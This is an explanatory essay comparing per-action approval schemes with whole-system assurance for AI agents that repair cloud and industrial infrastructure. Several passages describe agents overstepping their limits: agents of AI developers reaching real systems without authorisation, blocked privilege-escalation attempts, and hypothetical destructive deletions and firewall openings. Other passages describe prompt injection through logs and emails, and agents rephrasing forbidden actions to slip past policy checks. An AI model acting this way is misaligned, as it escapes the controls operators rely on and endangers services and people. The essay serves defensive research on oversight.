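# Assuring AI agents that act in infrastructure: approving each action or assuring the whole system

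## AI agents in infrastructure, and what there is to assure

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses a step, other software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses the next step, until the task is done or a limit stops it. Operators of computing infrastructure now give agents work that on-call engineers used to do, such as finding out why a service has slowed down, restarting it, changing a setting or adding capacity. These engineers are called site reliability engineers, or SREs, and several agents have "SRE" in their names. An agent that only writes a diagnosis can mislead people, but one that also makes the repair can take a service down or delete its data, so operators need some justification for letting it make repairs.

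The model only produces text, some of which is a request to use a tool, a function with a name and defined inputs ("restart this server"). Ordinary software passes the request to the infrastructure with a credential, which proves an identity that somebody has granted permissions. That identity can belong to someone other than the agent. According to Microsoft's documentation, its Azure SRE Agent first uses its assigned identity and, if that identity lacks a permission, can temporarily use an administrator's permissions if the administrator agrees.

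Scripts have held credentials of this kind for decades. Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* that engineers trusted scripts with them because they could read the code, test its paths, and rely on the same input always giving the same output. An agent, however, may respond to the same alert differently on different days. It is also open to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a log line or an incident ticket, and the agent reads them as part of its work and acts on them.

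On a cloud platform, agents act on the control plane, the interfaces through which engineers configure computing infrastructure, as opposed to the traffic it carries. Changes there come one at a time, and for many of them software can save the old configuration and restore it. The danger lies in changes with wide effects and in commands that cannot be undone, above all deletion. Malik and colleagues write that one misconfigured network device can cascade into a regional outage for millions of users. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes, such as pumps, breakers and valves. A command to a pump starts a physical process that continues by itself, and restoring a saved configuration does not undo damage such as flooding. *SoK*, a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure from the Australian research agency CSIRO (Thapa, Baruwal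 Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), adds that the plant has to keep running, much of the equipment is old, operators see only part of its state, there is little time for testing, and a late intervention may be useless.

### What agents may change today

According to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, the Azure SRE Agent can run any Azure command-line operation, including creating resources and assigning roles, limited only by its identity's permissions. A separate setting determines whether it asks for approval first. In Review mode, a person approves or denies each infrastructure change the agent proposes; in Autonomous mode, the agent acts and reports afterwards. Microsoft's *Run modes* recommends using Review for production incidents, watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, and then switching to Autonomous for the patterns that the user always approves. The agent as a whole starts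 in Review, but new incident response plans default to Autonomous, which is looser than Microsoft's advice. Approval covers only infrastructure operations, so the agent can send emails and post to chat channels without it.

In June 2026 the tools of Amazon Web Services' (AWS) DevOps Agent could not alter resources, apart from opening tickets and support cases, and AWS listed this first among its safeguards against prompt injection. AWS's *What's new* records that on August 25 the company introduced "directed actions", which are operations that an operator explicitly asks the agent to perform. Those that create or modify resources are off by default, and the audit log records which operator gave each approval. A third-party walkthrough, Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, quotes AWS's guide as saying that the agent refuses certain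 operations, such as changes to the permission boundaries that constrain it, even when its role permits them and the operator approves. AWS's *Document history* shows that by December 2 the agent could run a whole repair plan in chat, one stage at a time, with ways to stop the plan and roll it back. Customers who switch these features on now rely on an operator's approval for much of the protection that the agent's inability to alter resources provided in June.

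Operators who build their own agents differ just as widely, even within one company. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), from Microsoft's Azure Networking group, describes agents that find, diagnose and repair network faults in production. Their authority ranges from level 0 to level 4. At level 0, the agent advises and a human executes. At level 3, it acts alone in approved categories of incident, and at level 4 it may also refine its own procedures. If too many repairs in a category fail, the agent automatically drops to a lower level for that category. Malik reports that the system resolves over 90% of well-understood failures without a human, but doesn't give the number of incidents, so the figure is hard to assess.

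A month later Malik and colleagues described a much stricter arrangement. Their agents may read from the core platform and from network devices but may never write to either. When an agent has worked out a repair, it hands it to a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers wrote, reviewed and tested beforehand. Malik and colleagues report no unauthorised writes over eight months, and 47 detected attempts at privilege escalation, all blocked. These are again the operator's own figures, and the daily volumes are hard to reconcile, with thousands of operations in the abstract and 450 agent operations in the results table. The two papers may describe much the same practice, if "autonomous" repair in the earlier one includes handing over to a playbook, but neither makes this clear.

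*Deploy, Calibrate, Monitor, Heal* (2026) describes an agent at the permissive end of the range. It maintains Elasticsearch, a search database, and has access to the underlying host machines. Every five minutes it begins a new investigation, makes about 30 tool calls, and repairs what it finds with no human involved. Every outage whose cause lies outside an agent's reach is an argument for wider permissions. This agent was given host access because of an 18-hour outage caused by stale data from a different database, which was on the host's disk, where earlier versions of the agent could not look.

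Evidence of current practice is thinner for operational technology, and the advice is more cautious. Thapa and colleagues define "bounded deployment" as narrow permissions, tool access only through an intermediary, isolation, a way to roll back, and human approval. In their scenario, an assistant at an electricity transmission operator reads manuals, incident tickets and notes on the grid, then recommends a switching action, and a human operator decides whether to take it. An attacker who has tampered with one of the assistant's sources can still make it recommend something unsafe but plausible, and an operator short of time may accept it because it looks like normal procedure. Because the scenario is hypothetical, it shows how an advisory agent could fail but not how many plants let agents do more than advise.

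During 2026 it also emerged that AI developers' own agents, several of them in training or under test, had reached real systems without authorisation. SBS News reported one such case in September 2026, involving the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Although these agents were not assigned to repair infrastructure, the cases made assurance an urgent question for operators because the limits that developers believed they had placed on an agent had failed.

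### Where access control stops

Every cloud platform already checks an agent's requests through identity and access management (IAM), which records which identity may call which interface. Many operators add a policy engine, software that checks a request against written rules and returns a fixed answer. A typical rule forbids changes to a database outside maintenance hours. Both systems check whether a request is permitted. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) argues that IAM can determine whether an identity can call an interface, but not whether the live evidence justifies the call.

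The companion paper *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) illustrates the gap with two invented cases. In the first, an agent has to resolve a database connection timeout. The fault is in the routing, but the agent infers that a firewall is blocking traffic and writes a rule that opens the database to every internet address on every port. The change goes through because the syntax is correct and the agent's role includes managing firewall rules.

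In the other case, an agent told to keep a database's disk use below 80% sees a backup volume at 95% and looks for old files to remove. It finds a directory named "active", takes the word to mean backups still in progress, and deletes the contents, which it also has permission to do. The deleted files were the live restore points, the only copies from which the database could recover after a disk failure.

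The firewall case is the weaker argument of the two because it mostly shows that a rule was missing. A rule against opening a database to the whole internet is easy to write, and a policy engine would enforce it every time. The backup case is harder to fix with a rule. A rule could forbid the agent to delete anything on a backup volume, but clearing out old backups is part of its job. The agent misread a directory name, and somebody would have had to foresee that particular misreading to write a rule against it.

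Access control can take some account of context. Malik and colleagues propose a scheme that checks each request at five layers: the platform, the tool, the function within the tool, the values passed to the function, and the circumstances. A policy can let an agent read a device's details but not change them, bar any value that begins with "prod", or permit an operation only during an open incident and on at most ten devices. Most refusals came from the layer that inspects values, which suggests that coarser permissions would have allowed many of those requests. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that their rules match patterns of text and cannot express every constraint that depends on meaning.

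Borrowed credentials widen the gap. In the same scheme, an agent acts on behalf of a particular human and can never exceed that human's permissions. That limit can be loose, because companies give engineers broad access after training them and expect them to think before they use it. The agent inherits the access without the training, which is presumably why Malik and colleagues restrict its permissions further instead of relying on the human's limit.

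### Model, action, system

If permission is not enough, an operator has to gain confidence in something else, and there are three candidates.

One thing to assure is the model, alone or together with its tools, which a developer can test before release. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) is a recent benchmark for this. It tests agents in sustained operation with noisy alerts and overlapping faults, and scores them from the recorded evidence. Across ten methods and two underlying models, the best score was 41.3 out of 100; the agents often located a fault but rarely repaired it in time as the load grew. An operator can learn from such a test whether an agent is worth deploying, and for what. But the score mainly measures competence, since an agent that repairs too slowly loses points even if it harms nothing. And because the score is an average over test faults, it can't show whether a particular command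 to delete a directory will destroy the restore points.

Confidence can instead come from action certification, which means judging one proposed action before it runs and issuing a checkable approval for that action alone. The agent submits an execution contract rather than sending a command directly. The contract is a structured statement of the target, the operation, the conditions that must hold and often how to undo the change. In the backup case, the checker would have received a contract to delete a named directory, along with the observations that led the agent to propose it, and could have refused even though the agent had permission. Any approval would have covered only that deletion.

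System assurance, the broadest of the three, is justified confidence that the agent, its controls, its operators and the equipment together stay acceptably safe. It has to establish that the rules in force are current, that the evidence comes from a trustworthy source, that somebody can withdraw the agent's authority halfway through a repair, and that no route to the infrastructure bypasses the checks. Much of this can't be seen in any single proposal. He and Yu use "system-level assurance" for the mechanisms that establish these conditions. Thapa and colleagues' system-level trustworthiness is broader, requiring the whole workflow to remain bounded, observable, auditable and recoverable when telemetry degrades, information is missing and people are in a hurry. Their sense fits physical plant better, because failures there can include a tired operator or a sticking valve.

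An approval step is one of the controls in a system, so approving each action and assuring the whole system can be combined. People disagree about whether assurance should rely mainly on the quality of each approval or on the arrangements that approvals depend on to be meaningful.

### Two examples

He and Yu's *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* describes an operations agent repairing a degraded service. The agent proposes five steps to restore the service and find the cause, and each step carries its own risk.

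| Step | Proposed change | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Change a network rule | Private services become reachable from outside |
| 2 | Add machines | The expansion breaks a budget or a quota |
| 3 | Rotate the database credentials | Logins to the database fail |
| 4 | Roll back a release | An old vulnerability returns |
| 5 | Export diagnostic logs | Personal data leaks |

An experienced engineer might do all five on a bad night. IAM would allow all five if the agent's role covered them, but whether each one is sensible depends on details such as which network the rule opens and whose data the logs contain. A further question is whether five steps that each deserve approval can still cause harm in combination.

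The other example is hypothetical. An agent controls the flow into a water tank that supplies a small town. A sensor measures the water level, and every few minutes the agent chooses a new setting for the inlet valve, which takes time to move. The agent does not control how fast the town draws water. The tank can overflow if the inflow is too high or run dry if it is too low.

Here the agent repeats one kind of action all day. A list of who may send the command doesn't help, because the same setting is right in the early evening, when the tank is low and demand is high, and wrong at midnight, when the tank is nearly full and demand is low. Refusing a command can also be unsafe. If a checker rejects a new valve setting, the old one stays in force and water keeps flowing in, whereas rejecting the log export in step 5 leaves the logs where they are. A safe refusal therefore depends on calculating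 how much room the tank has left and on having something else that can close the valve in time.

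## The case for approving each action before it runs

An agent can misread an alert, make a bad plan and defend it fluently, but it causes harm only when other software carries out its command. The core argument for action certification is that a check just before that moment can prevent the harm, whatever went wrong earlier. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that orders the shutdown of a critical database server because it has misunderstood what the server is for. A check can refuse this command without working out why the agent was confused. He and Yu conclude that models should only propose actions, and that separate software should have the power to carry them out.

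Training an agent to be trustworthy only makes good behaviour more likely, and reading its reasoning doesn't verify that behaviour, because the explanation comes from the same model that makes the mistakes. Operators who buy an agent often have little other evidence that it is safe. The 2025 AI Agent Index, an audit of 30 deployed agents cited by He and Yu, found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of them.

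In the backup case, a log can show which agent deleted the restore points, but only after they are gone. A human reviewer can step in beforehand, but *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu) warns that reviewers who see dozens of harmless requests an hour begin to approve carelessly. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) adds that having a person approve every action defeats much of the purpose of delegating. An automatic check also runs before the action, and it isn't subject to fatigue. If the check doesn't depend on the agent's inner workings, an operator can change the model without having to justify the check again.

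### Fixed rules on tool calls

The simplest such check is a policy engine that examines every tool call. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) specifies one called the Open Agent Passport. Each agent has a "passport", a signed list of what it may do and the limits on each action, such as the largest payment it may make. The software that hosts the agent pauses each tool call before it runs while the engine checks it. The passport must be active and list this kind of action, rules for the action must exist, somebody must have verified the agent's identity thoroughly enough, and no rule may forbid the values in the request. If any check fails or the engine doesn't respond, the call doesn't run, which engineers call failing closed. The rules can only compare numbers and look values up in lists, so each check is certain to finish.

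This simplicity makes the engine hard to manipulate. An attacker can convince a model that a transfer is urgent and authorised, but that has no effect on a comparison between two numbers. Uchibeke tested this in a public contest with a $5,000 prize, in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into transferring money. The attempts succeeded 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy (788 attempts) and never under the strictest one (879 attempts).

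However, Uchibeke describes the strictest policy as one with no capabilities and a spending limit of $0, so legitimate customers couldn't have moved money either. (Another passage says that the policy permitted transfers to listed recipients, which is hard to reconcile with this.) The contest shows that attackers who had persuaded the model still couldn't get past the engine, but not how they would have fared against a policy loose enough to be useful. Uchibeke, who founded the company that develops the engine, also acknowledges that a series of permitted calls can together produce a forbidden result.

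Malik and colleagues provide evidence from real operations at Microsoft. Their engine first confirms the identity of both the agent and the human it acts for. It then applies the five layers of permission and refuses the request if any layer does not permit it. Decisions took 3.2 milliseconds on average, and the engine wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. Agents regularly tried to use tools they were not permitted to use because they had hallucinated capabilities. Refusing any action that no rule permits therefore guarded against ordinary mistakes as well as attacks.

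Rules also need upkeep. For the first three months Microsoft managed them centrally, and a change took a median of 5.3 days. Then it let the team that owns each tool write that tool's rules, and the median fell to 0.8 days. But Malik and colleagues acknowledge that safety now depends on every team knowing enough about security.

The eight months without an unauthorised write provide little evidence of how well an engine can judge repairs. Agents had to hand their repairs over to playbooks, so the engine never had to distinguish good repairs from bad ones.

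Some engines make finer distinctions. *Agentao* (2026) describes one that can allow a call, refuse it or ask for confirmation. It applies its strictest safety rules first, and a broad permission can't override a restriction on a specific task. *ActGov* (2026) considers where a value came from, because a value that is harmless when the user supplies it may be an attack when it comes from an untrusted email. A language model helps to classify the source, but fixed rules make the decision, which limits what an attacker gains by misleading the model.

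Rules catch a larger share of unsafe actions in some sets of cases than in others. In the prototype for *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, He and Yu found that rules blocked 93% of the unsafe proposals in their own benchmark. A second check, which tested whether each proposal was consistent with the agent's stated reasons, stopped the rest. In their later experiment for *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, static rules stopped only about 65% of the unsafe changes. Many of those unsafe changes were dangerous because of circumstances that the request did not show.

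### From a proposal to a score

He and Yu designed Semantic Quorum Assurance for such changes. A panel of language models, called validators, reviews each proposed change, and the change runs only if enough of them approve. The validators can't change anything themselves.

The agent starts by writing an execution contract. *OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026) introduced these contracts, along with a temporary identity for each approval. This identity can perform only the approved operation, on the named resource, for a limited time. In Semantic Quorum Assurance, the contract lists the proposed change and its invariants, which are conditions that must still hold after the change.

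One example contract is for deleting files more than 30 days old from a directory of historical backups, provided that at least one backup volume exists and the database is online. The example shows why invariants are not enough, though He and Yu did not intend it to. They call the first condition "active-restores-exist", but it only checks that a volume exists, and a volume still exists after an agent has emptied it.

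The contract comes with an evidence chain, a record of what the agent observed, what its tools returned and what reasons it gave. Cryptographic links between the entries make later tampering detectable. In the backup case, a reviewer could have used this record to question how the agent got from the directory listing to its reading of the word "active".

The control plane then estimates how much harm the change could do. This consequence score, R, runs from 0 to 1:

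R = 1 − (1 − R_base)(1 − ηU)

R_base = max(B·P, γI, λ·Data)

B is the blast radius, or how much of the infrastructure the change affects, and P is the level of privilege needed to make it. I is irreversibility, which is 1 for deleting files and 0 for an adjustment that disrupts nothing. Data is the sensitivity of the data involved. U is uncertainty, which rises when the evidence is short, stale or incomplete. All of these range from 0 to 1, as do γ, λ and η, the weights the operator sets for irreversibility, data sensitivity and uncertainty.

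Suppose an agent wants to delete a directory, with B = 0.3, P = 0.9, I = 1, Data = 0.5 and U = 0.5, and the operator has set γ and λ to 0.8 and η to 0.4. Then B·P is 0.27, γI is 0.8 and λ·Data is 0.4. R_base is the largest of these, 0.8. Since ηU is 0.2, R = 1 − (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.84.

Taking the maximum prevents the deletion from looking like a moderate risk just because it affects few machines. An average of the same three numbers would have been 0.49. Uncertainty adds only 0.04 here because the score is already high, but it would raise a base score of 0.1 to 0.28. However, with η at 0.4, a change that appears harmless on every other measure can't score above 0.4, even if the agent has no evidence at all. He and Yu also describe the inputs in words, without a procedure for measuring them, so two operators could score the same change quite differently.

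### How the panel votes

Changes with higher scores get stricter review. In the experiment, two validators reviewed the changes with the lowest scores, and seven reviewed those with the highest. He and Yu treat scores above 0.6 as high when they discuss costs, so the deletion in the example would presumably go to seven.

Validators differ in their model and in the role their prompt gives them. The six roles include a security auditor, a database administrator and a backup and recovery reviewer. To build a panel, the control plane ranks the eligible validators by their authority in the field, how much variety they would add, and whether they fill a required role that the panel still lacks. It adds them one at a time and skips any whose past errors coincide too often with those of a validator already on the panel. The higher the score, the less coincidence it allows. If it can't assemble a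 suitable panel, it refuses the change or escalates it.

Each validator works in a sealed environment, where it can reach its language model but not the infrastructure. It has the contract, the evidence chain and a read-only copy of the relevant system state. The copy lets the validator check facts beyond the agent's account, such as whether a directory holds the live restore points.

The validator votes for or against the change and gives its reasons. The control plane assigns the vote an assurance score between 0 and 1, based on evidence such as the validator's past accuracy, because a model's stated confidence is unreliable. The validator then signs a record containing the vote, digital fingerprints of the contract and the evidence, and the current epoch, a counter that rises when the system's state changes. Nobody can reuse the signature for a different contract, and it becomes invalid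 when the epoch changes.

To count the votes, the control plane multiplies each approving validator's assurance score by its authority weight and adds up the results. The total must reach a threshold that rises with R. Suppose four validators of weight 1 review a change with a threshold of 2.5, and three approve it, each with an assurance score of 0.9. The total is 2.7, which is enough. But some roles can veto certain changes. If the fourth validator is a backup reviewer with a veto and rejects the change with a high enough assurance score, the change still fails.

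An approved contract goes to the execution gate, the only component that can change the infrastructure. The gate repeats the panel selection, verifies the signatures and checks that the votes meet the conditions, so a compromised component that collects the votes can't substitute a panel more likely to approve. The gate also blocks the change if administrators have frozen the system or if the agent lacks ordinary permission. A prototype by He and Yu was built for Kubernetes, widely used software for running applications across many machines. Kubernetes can call an outside check before it saves a change.

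### What the experiment found

He and Yu tested the method on 500 scenarios that they generated from templates, covering Kubernetes, databases, and permissions and network security. They labelled 310 safe, 150 unsafe and 40 ambiguous. A change counted as unsafe if it would break an invariant, remove the means of recovery, grant excessive privileges or expose sensitive data.

The study used 100 scenarios to set the weights and thresholds and held out the other 400 for testing. The main results exclude 30 ambiguous test scenarios. Because language models vary in their answers, each of the remaining 370 scenarios was run with five random seeds, giving 600 trials of unsafe changes and 1,250 of safe ones.

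| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Static rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent reviews its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A panel from one model family | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Full method | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| Full method without the diversity rule | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Full method without vetoes | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| Full method without assurance weighting | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| Full method with generic roles | 14.8% | 15.1% |

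The full method's unsafe approval rate of 0.3% amounts to about two wrong approvals in 600 trials, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.8%. The practical effect of this rate depends on how many unsafe changes an agent proposes. The full method also turned down far fewer safe changes than the agent did when it reviewed itself, so the improvement did not come from refusing everything.

Of the four main methods, static rules refused the fewest safe changes and approved the most unsafe ones. The rules were applied only to the structured request, without the evidence chain, so they could not detect a hazard that depended on the circumstances. He and Yu report a rate of 34.7% for static rules over the 120 unsafe scenarios. A policy engine gives the same answer to the same request every time, so the rate should be 34.2% or 35.0%. He and Yu don't explain the difference, but it is too small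 to affect the comparison.

The last four rows of the table show what happened when He and Yu altered one part of the method. With generic roles instead of specific ones, the panel approved many more unsafe changes and refused almost five times as many safe ones. With vetoes, it stopped more unsafe changes but also refused a few more safe ones. He and Yu call these results preliminary.

The contribution of model variety is harder to judge. The panel from one family did no better than an agent reviewing itself, which suggests that its members made the same mistakes. But that panel used only compact, fast models, while the full method could also draw on two frontier models, so some of the gap between 21.0% and 0.3% may come from stronger models rather than variety. Removing the diversity rule raised unsafe approvals only to 6.9%, perhaps because panels chosen without it were often still mixed.

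None of the scenarios was a live change. He and Yu generalised 96 of the 150 unsafe ones from public incidents and common mistakes, but they wrote the templates and checked the labels themselves. They did not test physical plant or measure human reviewers. They assumed a median delay of 12 minutes for human review, compared with a measured median of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds for the panel, depending on the risk. Their experiment is good evidence that specialised validators can catch hazards that static rules miss in cases like these, but it gives no basis for expecting an error rate of 0.3% at a pumping station.

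### A valid approval and a safe change

He and Yu prove only one of their two claims about Semantic Quorum Assurance. The proven claim, which they call gate integrity, is that no change reaches the infrastructure without a valid contract, the right panel, properly signed votes and a current epoch. The proof assumes that every change must pass through the gate, that the gate works as designed, and that nobody has stolen the signing keys or tampered with the list of validators. Under those assumptions, an attacker can't reuse an old approval, move votes from one contract to another or choose a different panel.

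Gate integrity would hold even if the validators judged changes badly. If every member of a panel makes the same mistake, the gate receives a valid approval for an unsafe change.

Whether approved changes are safe is a matter of probability. He and Yu express the remaining risk as

Pr(approved | unsafe) ≤ Σ Pr(x | unsafe)

where each x is a pattern of validator errors that reaches the threshold without triggering a veto. One lists every combination of wrong approvals that would let an unsafe change through and adds up their probabilities. The difficulty is that nobody knows those probabilities. In the experiment, He and Yu estimated the risk from the held-out scenarios, and they say that operators must measure it again when the models, the prompts or the type of work change. An operator who knows only how often each validator errs, and how often each pair errs together, could assume the worst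 combination consistent with those figures. He and Yu leave that calculation for future work.

### Making the agent prove that an action is safe

Ciliberto and colleagues replace the panel's judgement with a mathematical proof wherever the conditions for safety are precise enough. The people responsible write down, in a formal language, what must hold at all times, and supply a model of what each tool can do. For every tool call, the agent must provide a proof that the conditions will hold throughout, in every case the models allow. A program called the Airlock works out the statement to be proved, checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. The idea comes from Necula's proof-carrying code (1997), in which a program comes with a proof of its own safety for the recipient to check.

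Finding a proof may take a long search, but checking one is easy, just as checking a solved puzzle is easier than solving it. The untrusted agent finds the proof, so the software that everyone has to trust only needs to check it and can stay small.

In the main example, a travel agency's agent arranges a trip for a family. The agent may commit at most €2,000, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send a passport only to the consulate. It first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission and has no rating yet. It can't produce a valid proof, because the statement it would have to prove is false. Later it receives a malicious email with instructions to send the passport to another address. It tries to comply, and the call fails for the same reason. The Airlock blocks both actions without having to detect the conflict of interest or the prompt injection.

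This approach also means that people who write rules don't have to foresee every situation in which a permitted action could do harm. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. It is easy to define a crash, but much harder to list the situations in which braking or accelerating would cause one. With proofs, people state what must hold, and the agent justifies each action in its current situation. For instance, people can limit total spending without setting a separate limit on every payment.

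In the backup case, the condition might be that a restorable copy of the database always exists. The agent would then have to prove that such a copy would survive the deletion, rather than guess what "active" means. But somebody would first have to write a model of the deletion tool that specifies which copies are restorable, and then keep it accurate.

The guarantee covers any agent, including a malicious one, but it fails if the model of a tool is wrong or if the agent can reach the protected system some other way. Some conditions are also hard to define formally. For hotel ratings, for example, the parties agree in advance on a language model and a prompt, and then treat the ratings it produces as the truth. When a contract relies on a judgement like that, the proof is no more reliable than the language model that made the judgement, so the uncertainty about validators applies here too.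 Ciliberto and colleagues have also developed the method only for one agent under one contract, whereas several agents and engineers may be changing the same infrastructure at once.

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes a related scheme in which the agent attaches a short cryptographic certificate to its action. The operator can use the certificate to check that the action satisfies an agreed condition, without repeating the agent's computation or seeing all the private data behind it. This would help the operator when the agent belongs to another company.

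### Certificates that other systems can check

Large operators run agents on several platforms, which record the same action in different ways. Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, notes that publishing data may appear as a shell command on one platform, a tool call on another and a change in a hosted session on a third. This makes it hard to tell afterwards who authorised what. Wang proposes a portable certificate with the same fields on every platform. It contains a description of the action and its authorisation, receipts from the software that ran it, records of human approvals, the material needed to replay the decision, and cryptographic references that help reveal later changes.

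The system builds the certificate at five checkpoints. It decides whether the action is admissible, opens a record, notes the assumptions behind the decision, waits for a human if the rules require one, and records the outcome. "Proof" here means evidence that somebody can replay later. Unlike the proofs the Airlock checks, it does not establish that the action meets any stated condition.

One particularly useful group of fields describes what the action touches outside the organisation, including whether the destination is public, whose account the agent used and whether anyone can reverse the effect. Another particularly useful field records whether the approval could have stopped the action. On some platforms the checker can pause an action before it takes effect, while on others it only receives a report afterwards, which Wang marks as "observe-only". Without this field, an operator could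 mistake a log entry for an approval.

Wang replayed 24 scenarios on four types of platform, which gave 96 traces. The system reached the expected decision on all of them, compared with 58.3% for static rules. Without the information about outside effects, its score fell to 87.5%. Wang works for a company, Ond Holdings, and the scenarios and thresholds are not public, so outsiders can't check the perfect score. A result more relevant to practice is that the receipts covered only 51.6% of the stages they should have, because some platforms offered little control before the event.

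A certificate must also specify exactly what it approves. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires every value in the action to be final before anyone decides whether to approve it. If the agent later changes the target or an amount, it needs a new decision. All required evidence must be valid, and the action is refused if any of it is missing, expired, contradictory or of unknown status.

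Wu and colleagues also separate the decision to approve an action from the power to perform it. After approval, the system can issue a grant that lets the agent perform that action once, subject to a further check at the moment of use. They built a small implementation for financial transfers and ran 100 trials, each with 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant. Exactly one attempt succeeded in each trial.

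According to Wu and colleagues, even with a valid certificate, the action may not be what the human wanted, the evidence may be false, the equipment may not carry out the action faithfully, and the agent may have another route to the system that avoids the check. *Proof of Execution* (2026) separates assumptions about the deployment from those about the cryptography and gives them their own terms in its bound on error. It also shows that one of these assumptions, that the record is complete, follows from a design in which only the component that carries out actions, called a broker, holds the credentials to do so. If the agent has its own credentials, it can change the infrastructure without asking for approval.

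## The case for assuring the whole system

People who favour system assurance argue that every approval depends on certain conditions. They see safety as a property of a whole system in a particular setting, so they think engineers should treat the agent as an untrusted component and base their confidence on the rest of the system.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, argue for assuring the whole system, drawing on long experience with critical systems such as flight control. They point out that the harm a system can do lies in its surroundings, which is why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aeroplane. Similarly, nobody can judge a valve setting at the water tank without knowing the water level and the demand.

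Accidents can also happen when every part works as its designers intended. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines on landing. Sensors in the legs were meant to detect the landing, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected those signals but left them out of the software's requirements. The software treated them as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. A checker that judged the shutdown command on the same signals would have approved it.

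In a less serious case, a car rental company in coastal Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the cars travelled on ferries, the devices disabled them all, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Inspecting the device or the ferry alone would not have revealed a fault.

### Treating the agent as an untrusted part

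Developers usually respond to an unreliable agent by trying to improve the model. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, call this the pursuit of "safe AI" and want engineers to pursue the "safe use of AI" instead. Nobody knows exactly how a language model works, and it has huge numbers of individually rare defects, so training is bound to miss some of them. Bloomfield and Rushby would treat the model as a black box and have something outside it check what it does. This is feasible in a self-driving car because the AI runs alongside plenty of conventional software, which engineers understand.

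The approach gets harder as AI takes over more of the system. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that it is difficult even to specify correct behaviour for a general-purpose agent, and that a checker for a system built mostly of AI will probably need AI too. An infrastructure agent contains a general-purpose model, but its job is often narrow enough for an operator to list the harms it could do, so engineers can design the system to prevent them. The paper is a two-page position statement without measurements. It also claims that aligning opaque models is intractable, which is stronger than necessary, since external checks would be worth having even if alignment were only unreliable.

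*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar position from the study of human error. Critical systems have always depended on people, who improvise, make mistakes and sometimes break rules. The "person approach" treats an error as a fault in the individual, to be corrected by training or discipline. Retraining a model after a bad action takes the same approach. The "system approach" assumes that people will make errors and changes their surroundings to make those errors rarer and less damaging.

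An example from Leveson and Thomas shows how much the two diagnoses can differ. The pedals in a university's flight simulator kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator's software left out the small dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop, so pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. The university could have retrained the pilots or bought stronger pedals, but the best repair was to the software.

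Bellay and colleagues find a counterpart in AI agents for each of twelve well-known causes of human error. Fatigue, for instance, corresponds to a task that needs more context than the agent can process, which makes it lose its earlier instructions. Some of these weaknesses directly affect approval. An agent may reject an action because policy forbids it, then rephrase essentially the same action several times until one version gets past the policy. A tool can also have a misleading name; their example is a function called "deliver pizza" that fires a cannon. The agent that deleted the directory named "active" had a similar problem. The remedies they suggest include interfaces that accept only a restricted language and reject unreasonable values.

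The paper appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas, and Bellay and colleagues did not test any of these remedies. They also acknowledge that the analogy is limited because an agent is often less stable than a person. A small change in an agent's input can greatly change what it does, so a safeguard that works for tired engineers may not work for an agent.

Thapa and colleagues make the broadest version of the argument for infrastructure. They reviewed 226 sources and sorted the risks by how they arise and spread instead of by type of attack. If many operators use the same model, one compromise can reach all of them. Automated protection systems can also react to one another and amplify a disturbance that each was meant to dampen. A check on a single operator's command would be unlikely to reveal either problem. But the evidence for such cascades is limited. Only 23 of the sources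 dealt with them, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attackers and defenders, and these are counts of publications, not incidents.

Thapa and colleagues also want operators to measure the time from the start of unsafe behaviour to its containment, whereas researchers usually report a detector's accuracy. Suppose the tank will overflow in ten minutes. Software raises the alarm after one minute, an operator needs four minutes to notice and understand it and three more to get permission to act, and the valve takes three to close. That adds up to 11 minutes, so the tank overflows even with an excellent detector.

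### Defining the system and its hazards

In the traditional process that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, engineers first define the environment and what the system must achieve in it. They look for hazards (circumstances that could lead to harm), write safety requirements to deal with them, and check that the requirements cover them all. After that, they specify how the system will work, build it and verify that it meets the requirements. They bring the whole argument together in an assurance case.

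Verification gets most of the attention in AI, but according to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify the system against its requirements. The accidents happened because the requirements themselves were wrong or incomplete. In the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the designers had not dealt with a fault in a single sensor.

This record is a serious argument against relying on approvals alone. The Airlock of Ciliberto and colleagues can prove that an action satisfies a stated condition, but somebody has to state the right condition, and aircraft makers have failed at that step. Bloomfield and Rushby object for the same reason to "Guaranteed Safe AI", a research programme that combines a formal specification, a model of the world and a verifier. They find that it covers three of their eight steps and omits hazard analysis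 and the validation of requirements, which are among the hardest.

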